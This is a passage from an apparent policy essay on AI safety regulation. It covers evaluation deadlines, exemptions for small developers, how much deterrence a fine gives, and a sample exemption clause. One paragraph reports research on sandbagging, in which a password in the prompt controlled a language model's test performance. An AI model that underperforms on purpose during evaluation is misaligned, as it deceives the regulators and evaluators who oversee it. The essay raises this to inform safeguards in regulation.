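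The United States has tried both defaults for what happens when a regulator misses its deadline to review a new chemical. Under a 1976 law, a company that notified EPA of a new chemical could usually start making it after 90 days unless the agency intervened. Congress reversed this in 2016 by requiring EPA to reach a decision before production begins. If EPA is late, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that EPA usually missed the deadline. The new default prevents companies from selling unreviewed chemicals, but it also lets the agency's delays hold up their production.

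Deadlines may also weaken reviews that finish on time. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that medicines approved shortly before the US regulator's deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Staff at the regulator disputed this finding using their own data. If the finding is correct, an AI evaluator could meet every deadline and still miss dangers that a longer test would have found.

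### Deadlines in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no clause that permits release after a missed evaluation deadline, and it needs none because it does not require a government evaluation before release. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that its main sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

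Delays by officials could still exempt companies from another of the bill's duties. The bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. That duty would begin one year after the government first licenses an organisation with room for a client, or 90 days after the developer meets these thresholds, whichever is later. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for issuing a licence, so the duty would never begin if they never licensed anyone.

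The bill also sets time limits on emergency orders, which the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes these orders as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide the case. If both used all their time, five days would remain to issue a final order. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed if the Secretary made a new finding of imminent risk.

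If the government misses the 45-day limit, a developer could put a suspended model back into use even if the danger has not changed since the first order. This is because the Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed.

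## How to design an exemption that keeps the mandate effective

A legislature that wants to spare small AI developers can reduce their paperwork or excuse them from the safety duty of finding out whether their models are dangerous. If it reduces only the paperwork, a developer must still find this out but might report the answer in two pages instead of eighty.

The three US state laws mostly still require paperwork from smaller companies but exempt them from the underlying safety duty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's text in May, requires a smaller developer's report to include the model's release date, supported languages, types of output and intended uses. Only large developers must add their assessments of catastrophic risk. A start-up with few sales therefore doesn't have to disclose whether its frontier model could help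 someone design a pathogen.

A safer concession would keep the test and shorten the report, although small companies may object that testing is the expensive part. Those near the frontier can presumably afford a safety test if they can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, for which Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million. Cost is a stronger objection for a small team that builds a capable model cheaply from an existing one, and public funding could pay for that team's test.

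### Who decides, and on what evidence

Exemptions tend to be rarer when an outsider reviews them. In Britain, they nearly tripled within a year after people could sign a declaration instead of needing a magistrate's decision. In California, medical exemptions fell back after the state began checking doctors' certificates. But low numbers do not prove that reviewers chose the right cases, and British magistrates treated similar claims very differently.

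AI regulators also face a problem of scale. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found more than a million models on Hugging Face, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Qualified reviewers are scarce too. Latham & Watkins expects that few candidates will at first meet Illinois's requirements for auditors, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

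Regulators can require prior approval only for the exemptions that matter most. If a full review took three specialists a month, a team of nine could complete 36 a year. That might be enough to cover every model near the frontier. Developers of modest models could file a short notice instead, and developers of trivial models could file nothing.

Whoever decides on an exemption should consider the danger the system poses, not just the applicant's finances. For internal research models, Kwon and Casper suggest judging a system by what it does rather than what the company calls it. Duties could begin when the company relies on the model for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. However, regulators would have to rely largely on the company's own account. Kwon and Casper also mention an alternative, which is to limit the total computation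 a model may perform before its developer has to comply. Such a limit is harder to game, but a model can do serious harm with little computation.

For open releases, Yew and colleagues want technical standards to specify what a developer must publish and which licences qualify. They also suggest that independent parties carry out risk assessments that companies now do themselves.

Test results can also mislead. Yew and colleagues warn that a developer could report only the tests that make its model look weak ("benchmark shopping") or make the model underperform ("sandbagging"). They cite research in which a password in the prompt controlled how well a language model scored, and compare this to the Volkswagen cars that cut their emissions only during tests. The regulator should therefore choose the tests, and evaluators should be free to retrain the model to look for hidden abilities.

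### Registration, expiry and caps

An exemption that nobody has to register is hard to challenge, as New York City's hiring law showed. In Illinois, large developers must file their details with the state from January 2027, and the May amendment requires the state to publish a list of them. But a developer that considers itself below the $500 million revenue threshold does not file, so it will not appear on the list. A one-page public notice from each such developer would give competitors, journalists and former employees a specific claim to check. No study has yet measured how much registration reduces false claims about AI, so the main argument for it is that it makes them easier to find.

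An expiry date makes the beneficiary or the legislature act to keep the exemption, but it is weak protection on its own. American refineries had to apply for exemptions every year, yet the number granted still rose fivefold in two years. Renewal should require new evidence, such as a fresh test with current methods.

Expiry dates also help answer the objection that a law without exemptions may never pass. CSIS points out that disputes over definitions and scope have often held up AI legislation. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Legislators later raised it to $500 million to satisfy opponents, according to a second analysis by the same committee.

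*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, considers this clear and limited scope a strength. But opposition to AI regulation can fade quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's audit requirement, which passed the state House unanimously in 2026 and drew only five votes against it in the Senate, according to the Daily Herald. If California had agreed to the $500 million threshold only until 2028, with a return to $100 million unless legislators voted otherwise, supporters of a broader law would not have needed a new majority to lower it.

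A cap on exemptions limits the damage from many small mistakes. The federal vehicle rules have one, though the refinery rules do not. For AI, the cap should apply to the total risk of exempt models, since the number of exempt companies is a poor measure of danger. A regulator could, for instance, allow no more than five exempt models of moderate risk at a time and require a full assessment of the sixth. This may seem unfair to the sixth applicant, whose model could be no worse than the others, and the risk ratings would be rough. The unfairness is tolerable if the applicant only has to meet the ordinary duties and can still enter the market.

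### Substitute duties and events that end an exemption

A substitute duty should reduce the same danger as the original. In a promising example from Illinois, a developer can meet the state's requirements by following a federal law or guidance document that the state agency has designated as substantially equivalent or stricter. Under the May amendment, the federal rules must include independent audits, the developer must declare that it is using this route, and a breach of the federal rules counts as a breach of the state law. This is far stricter than OpenAI's 2025 proposal to California, under which signing a voluntary agreement would have been enough. The Illinois rule has not been tested in practice because no comparable federal audit requirement exists.

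An exemption should also end when the facts that justified it change. Kwon and Casper propose reassessment when a model shows a new dangerous capability, is used for high-stakes work or appears in a pattern of incidents. Developers might train models to stay just below these triggers, and officials would have to keep updating the triggers. Kwon and Casper also suggest that companies log every modification, so that an inspector could compare the current model with the version that received the exemption.

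The trigger should depend on what the model can do, not how the developer changed it. Yew and colleagues point out that a company can often adapt a model with carefully designed prompts instead of further training and then claim that it has not substantially modified the model. Pistillo and Villalobos add up fine-tuning across rounds, so that a developer could not avoid their 15% limit by splitting the work, and would require a report when the total crosses that limit.

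### What a false claim should cost

Suppose a developer gains G by falsely claiming an exemption. With probability p the authorities catch it, and it pays a fine F but keeps the gain. A developer that cares only about money is deterred when

pF > G, or p > G/F

The risky developer in the earlier example gained $32 million by avoiding a test. If its annual turnover is $2 billion, a fine of 3% would be $60 million, so the chance of detection must exceed 32/60, or 53%, to deter it. If the developer must also take the test once caught, the required chance falls to 32/(32 + 60), or about 35%.

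| Maximum fine | Detection needed if the developer keeps the gain | Detection needed if it must then take the test |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (Illinois, first violation) | No rate is enough | 97% |
| $3 million (Illinois, later violations) | No rate is enough | 91% |
| $20 million (1% of turnover) | No rate is enough | 62% |
| $60 million (3% of turnover) | 53% | 35% |

The table leaves out the cost of applying for the exemption. Including it would lower these rates somewhat. The Illinois limits apply to each violation, so an attorney general who proved twelve could seek up to $34 million. Even then, the chance of detection would have to be 94% to deter a developer that kept the gain. The state's separate penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, which would take almost 88 years to reach $32 million.

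The two percentages in the table come from the EU AI Act. Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. The higher figure applies in each case. If officials fine a large company only for the false form, the fine might therefore be less than the gain, while a fine for the missing safety work could exceed it.

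Fines based on turnover have little effect on a well-funded start-up with few sales. A 3% fine on a turnover of $20 million is $600,000. A legislature could instead base the fine on the cost of training the model, but a company still cannot pay more than it owns.

Honest mistakes, especially by small companies without lawyers, should be treated differently from deliberate attempts to avoid the rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, a provider that wrongly classified its system as low-risk without intending to avoid the rules can escape a fine by correcting the problem in time. Illinois protects a developer's statements about catastrophic risk if they are reasonable and made in good faith, the National Law Review reports. A developer that declared its model harmless without testing it should not meet that standard.

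### How likely detection is

A high fine does little to deter false claims if they are rarely detected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a contrasting example, in which a hypothetical company under India's data protection law spends 100 million rupees a year on compliance, while a sanctioned breach would cost it 2.5 billion in fines and 1 billion in lost reputation. The company does better to comply if the chance of a sanctioned breach exceeds 2.9%. With a penalty this large, enforcement capacity matters more than a higher fine. In the AI example, the $60 million fine is less than twice the gain, so the regulator needs a much higher detection rate.

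Actual detection rates may be very low. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. State auditors found 17 potential violations of New York City's hiring law, while city officials had found one problem. If all 17 were real, the city detected about 6% of them. At that rate, a fine would have to exceed $544 million to cancel a gain of $32 million.

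Random inspections can raise the detection rate without a large staff. If a regulator inspected a third of exempt developers each year, and inspections exposed 80% of the false claims they checked, it would catch 27% of false claims in the first year and 61% within three years. With the $60 million fine, that would be enough to deter false claims, as long as a developer could not collect its gain and close down before the inspectors arrived.

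It takes less to deter a rational developer than to prevent harm. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have agreed to restrain AI development. In one example, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make secret cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By the model's formula, reducing that chance to 10% would take about six times as many findings per month. Companies differ from states, but a regulator has the same reason to aim above the minimum needed for deterrence, because some developers will misjudge the odds or care more about winning a race than about the fine.

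### Deterrents other than fines

A court order can cost a company more than the fines in the table. The developer with a $2 billion turnover sells about $5.5 million of services a day, so a six-day suspension would interrupt $33 million in sales, although the developer would lose less than that in profit. The penalty section of the Illinois amendment provides only for fines, but the amendment preserves remedies under other laws. In the EU, an authority can restrict or withdraw a system if its provider fails to correct it in time. Officials may hesitate to use this power against a product that hospitals or banks depend on.

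Kwon and Casper suggest barring a company from releasing models until its internal models comply, and making executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent those internal models. Personal liability would help where a start-up has too little money to pay a fine. But prosecutors would need proof of what an executive knew. Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential because employees may be the only reliable source of that evidence.

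*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting governments make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance. The threat of losing access would be serious for a company planning its next big training run, but would matter less to one that already owned its chips or needed only a few to distil an existing model.

Reputational damage can add to the deterrent effect of a small fine. If a public finding of deception cost the developer $100 million in lost contracts, that loss and the $3 million fine would together deter deception at a detection rate above 31%. This works only if the regulator publishes its findings and customers care about them.

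A deposit could discourage risky applicants more than safe ones, whereas paperwork costs every applicant about the same. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a provider pays an entry fee and receives a licence whose value depends on evidence about its model. The regulator sets the terms so that a non-compliant provider cannot expect to recover the fee and therefore stays out. An exemption could similarly require a deposit that the developer loses if its model fails a random test. In the earlier example, the risky developer has a 30% chance of failing and the safe one has a 2% chance, so the risky developer would expect to lose 15 times as much of its deposit. Using a deposit this way assumes that developers know their chances of failing, and a small company might need an insurer to provide the money.

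### A sample exemption for a small open-weight developer

Suppose a law requires anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁴ operations to test it, follow a published safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The hypothetical clause below would exempt small developers of open-weight models from most of the procedural requirements but not from testing. The figures are only examples.

1. A developer may claim this exemption for a model whose weights it plans to publish if, in the past year, it spent less than $100 million on AI and had revenue below $50 million. It must include its affiliates, and anyone who supplied over a quarter of the training compute or will receive the model before the public. A university or other non-profit counts only its own AI spending, but must include such partners in full.
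2. The developer does not need a full safety framework or an annual audit. It must still have the model tested, report serious incidents and tell the truth about risks.
3. At least 60 days before publication, the developer files a two-page notice that gives the model's training compute, the developer's owners and any model from which the new one learned. The regulator publishes the notice without trade secrets.
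4. A public laboratory tests the model free of charge and rates its risk as low, moderate or high. A low-risk model is exempt. A moderate-risk model is exempt if fewer than five others hold an exemption at the time. A high-risk model is not exempt.
5. If the laboratory has not finished within 60 days, it may take 30 more. After that, the developer may choose an approved outside tester at the state's expense. It may not publish an untested model.
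6. The exemption covers one version of the model for one year. It ends early if the developer outgrows the limits, or if a change or an incident shows that the model belongs in a higher risk group. The developer must report such an event within two weeks and stop distributing the model until it meets the full duties.
7. A developer that corrects an honest mistake within 30 days pays no fine. One that knowingly files a false notice must take the full assessment, may not claim the exemption for five years, and pays up to 3% of its group's turnover or three times the model's training cost, whichever is higher.

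The fifth rule avoids automatic release when officials are late, but it is the most open to a free-speech challenge in the United States.

### Three applicants

A private university with an annual income of $3 billion trains a biology model for about $2 million. If its income counted as revenue, tuition fees and hospital bills unrelated to AI would put it over the limit. The clause is based instead on its AI spending, which is $40 million, so the university qualifies for the exemption. The laboratory rates the model as low-risk, and the researchers publish it after filing two pages.

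If a drug company supplied half the computing power and will receive the model three months early, the university must count the company's revenue toward the limit. That revenue exceeds the limit, so the university does not qualify for the exemption. Without this rule, a large firm could use a university's exemption for its own product.

The second applicant is a company with twelve employees and no sales, wholly owned by a developer with $2 billion in revenue. It fails the first rule because the parent company's revenue counts. The parent might then sell 60% of the shares to friendly investors so that it no longer formally controls the smaller company. If the parent still supplied most of the smaller company's chips, the parent's revenue would still count.

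The parent could try to hide the arrangement. The Illinois amendment requires large private developers to name everyone who owns at least 5% of them, and the sample notice would require similar information from small ones. The regulator might still not learn of a secret side agreement until an employee reported it. The fine would then depend on the whole group's turnover if the state could prove the connection. If it couldn't, 3% of the smaller company's turnover would be nothing, and the fine would depend only on the training cost.

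The third applicant is a start-up with $8 million in revenue. It spends about $20 million to distil a model using 2 × 10²⁵ operations and expects a low rating. California's SB 53 would not cover the model because it falls below 10²⁶ operations. Under the sample clause, the laboratory finds that the model can break into well-defended computer networks and rates it high-risk. The start-up pays no fine because its notice was truthful, but it loses the exemption and must meet the full duties before it publishes the weights. It could also offer the model only through its own servers, where it can block misuse.

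If the laboratory missed this ability, the start-up could lawfully publish the model. If users discovered three months later that connecting the model to new software tools made it dangerous, the exemption would end and the start-up would have to stop distributing it, but nobody could recall the existing copies. For open-weight models, the test before release therefore provides most of the protection. The regulator could easily detect whether the start-up had published a different version from the one the laboratory tested by downloading the published weights and comparing the two.

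### Public money for tests

Free testing would remove the best reason for excusing small developers from the safety duty. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing that could supply some of the hardware. The funding could follow Illinois's model, which requires each large developer to pay a share of what the state spends on administering the law.

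If 40 small developers a year each needed a test that cost $250,000, the total would be $10 million. Five large developers sharing that cost equally would each pay $2 million, or 0.4% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer large under the state laws. The large companies would object to paying for tests of their competitors' models, but they would benefit if the tests prevented an accident that damaged trust in the whole industry. To protect the laboratory's independence, the state should collect the money and give the companies no say in how the laboratory spends it.

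Funding alone will not produce enough evaluators quickly. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues write that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Until it does, the public laboratory would have to test the most capable models first, and some small developers would have to wait.

### Figures a regulator should publish

Regular figures can reveal that an exemption is weakening the mandate before an accident does.

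| Figure to publish | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Claims, approvals and refusals for each exemption | Claims rise sharply although the rules have not changed |
| Estimated share of total risk from exempt models | The share grows while the number of exemptions stays the same |
| Failure rates in random tests of exempt and non-exempt models | Exempt models fail more often |
| Capability scores of models just below a compute threshold | Many perform as well as models above it |
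| Developers that move from one exemption to another | Several switch soon after an exemption closes |
| Age and renewals of exemptions | Temporary exemptions last for many years |
| Tests unfinished at the deadline | The backlog grows each quarter |
| False claims found by the regulator and by a second team | The second team finds many that the regulator missed |

The last row also gives an estimate of p, the chance of detection. Suppose the regulator and an independent team separately examine the same exempt developers. The regulator finds six false claims and the team finds eight, including four that the regulator also found. The regulator found half of the team's cases, so its detection rate is about 50%. That is slightly below the 53% needed in the earlier example, so the regulator would have to inspect more often or seek a higher fine. The estimate is rough with so few cases, and it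 will be too high if both tend to miss the same well-hidden claims.

Current reporting plans leave most of these figures out. The Illinois amendment requires an annual report starting in January 2029. The report must cover safety incidents, in anonymised and combined form, and any recommended changes to the law, but the amendment does not specifically require data on exemptions. Anonymous totals are of limited use when only a few companies are involved, because readers can often guess which company a figure describes but cannot check. A regulator could instead name each company that holds an exemption, publish the exemption's ground and expiry date, and withhold only technical details that would help a competitor or an attacker.
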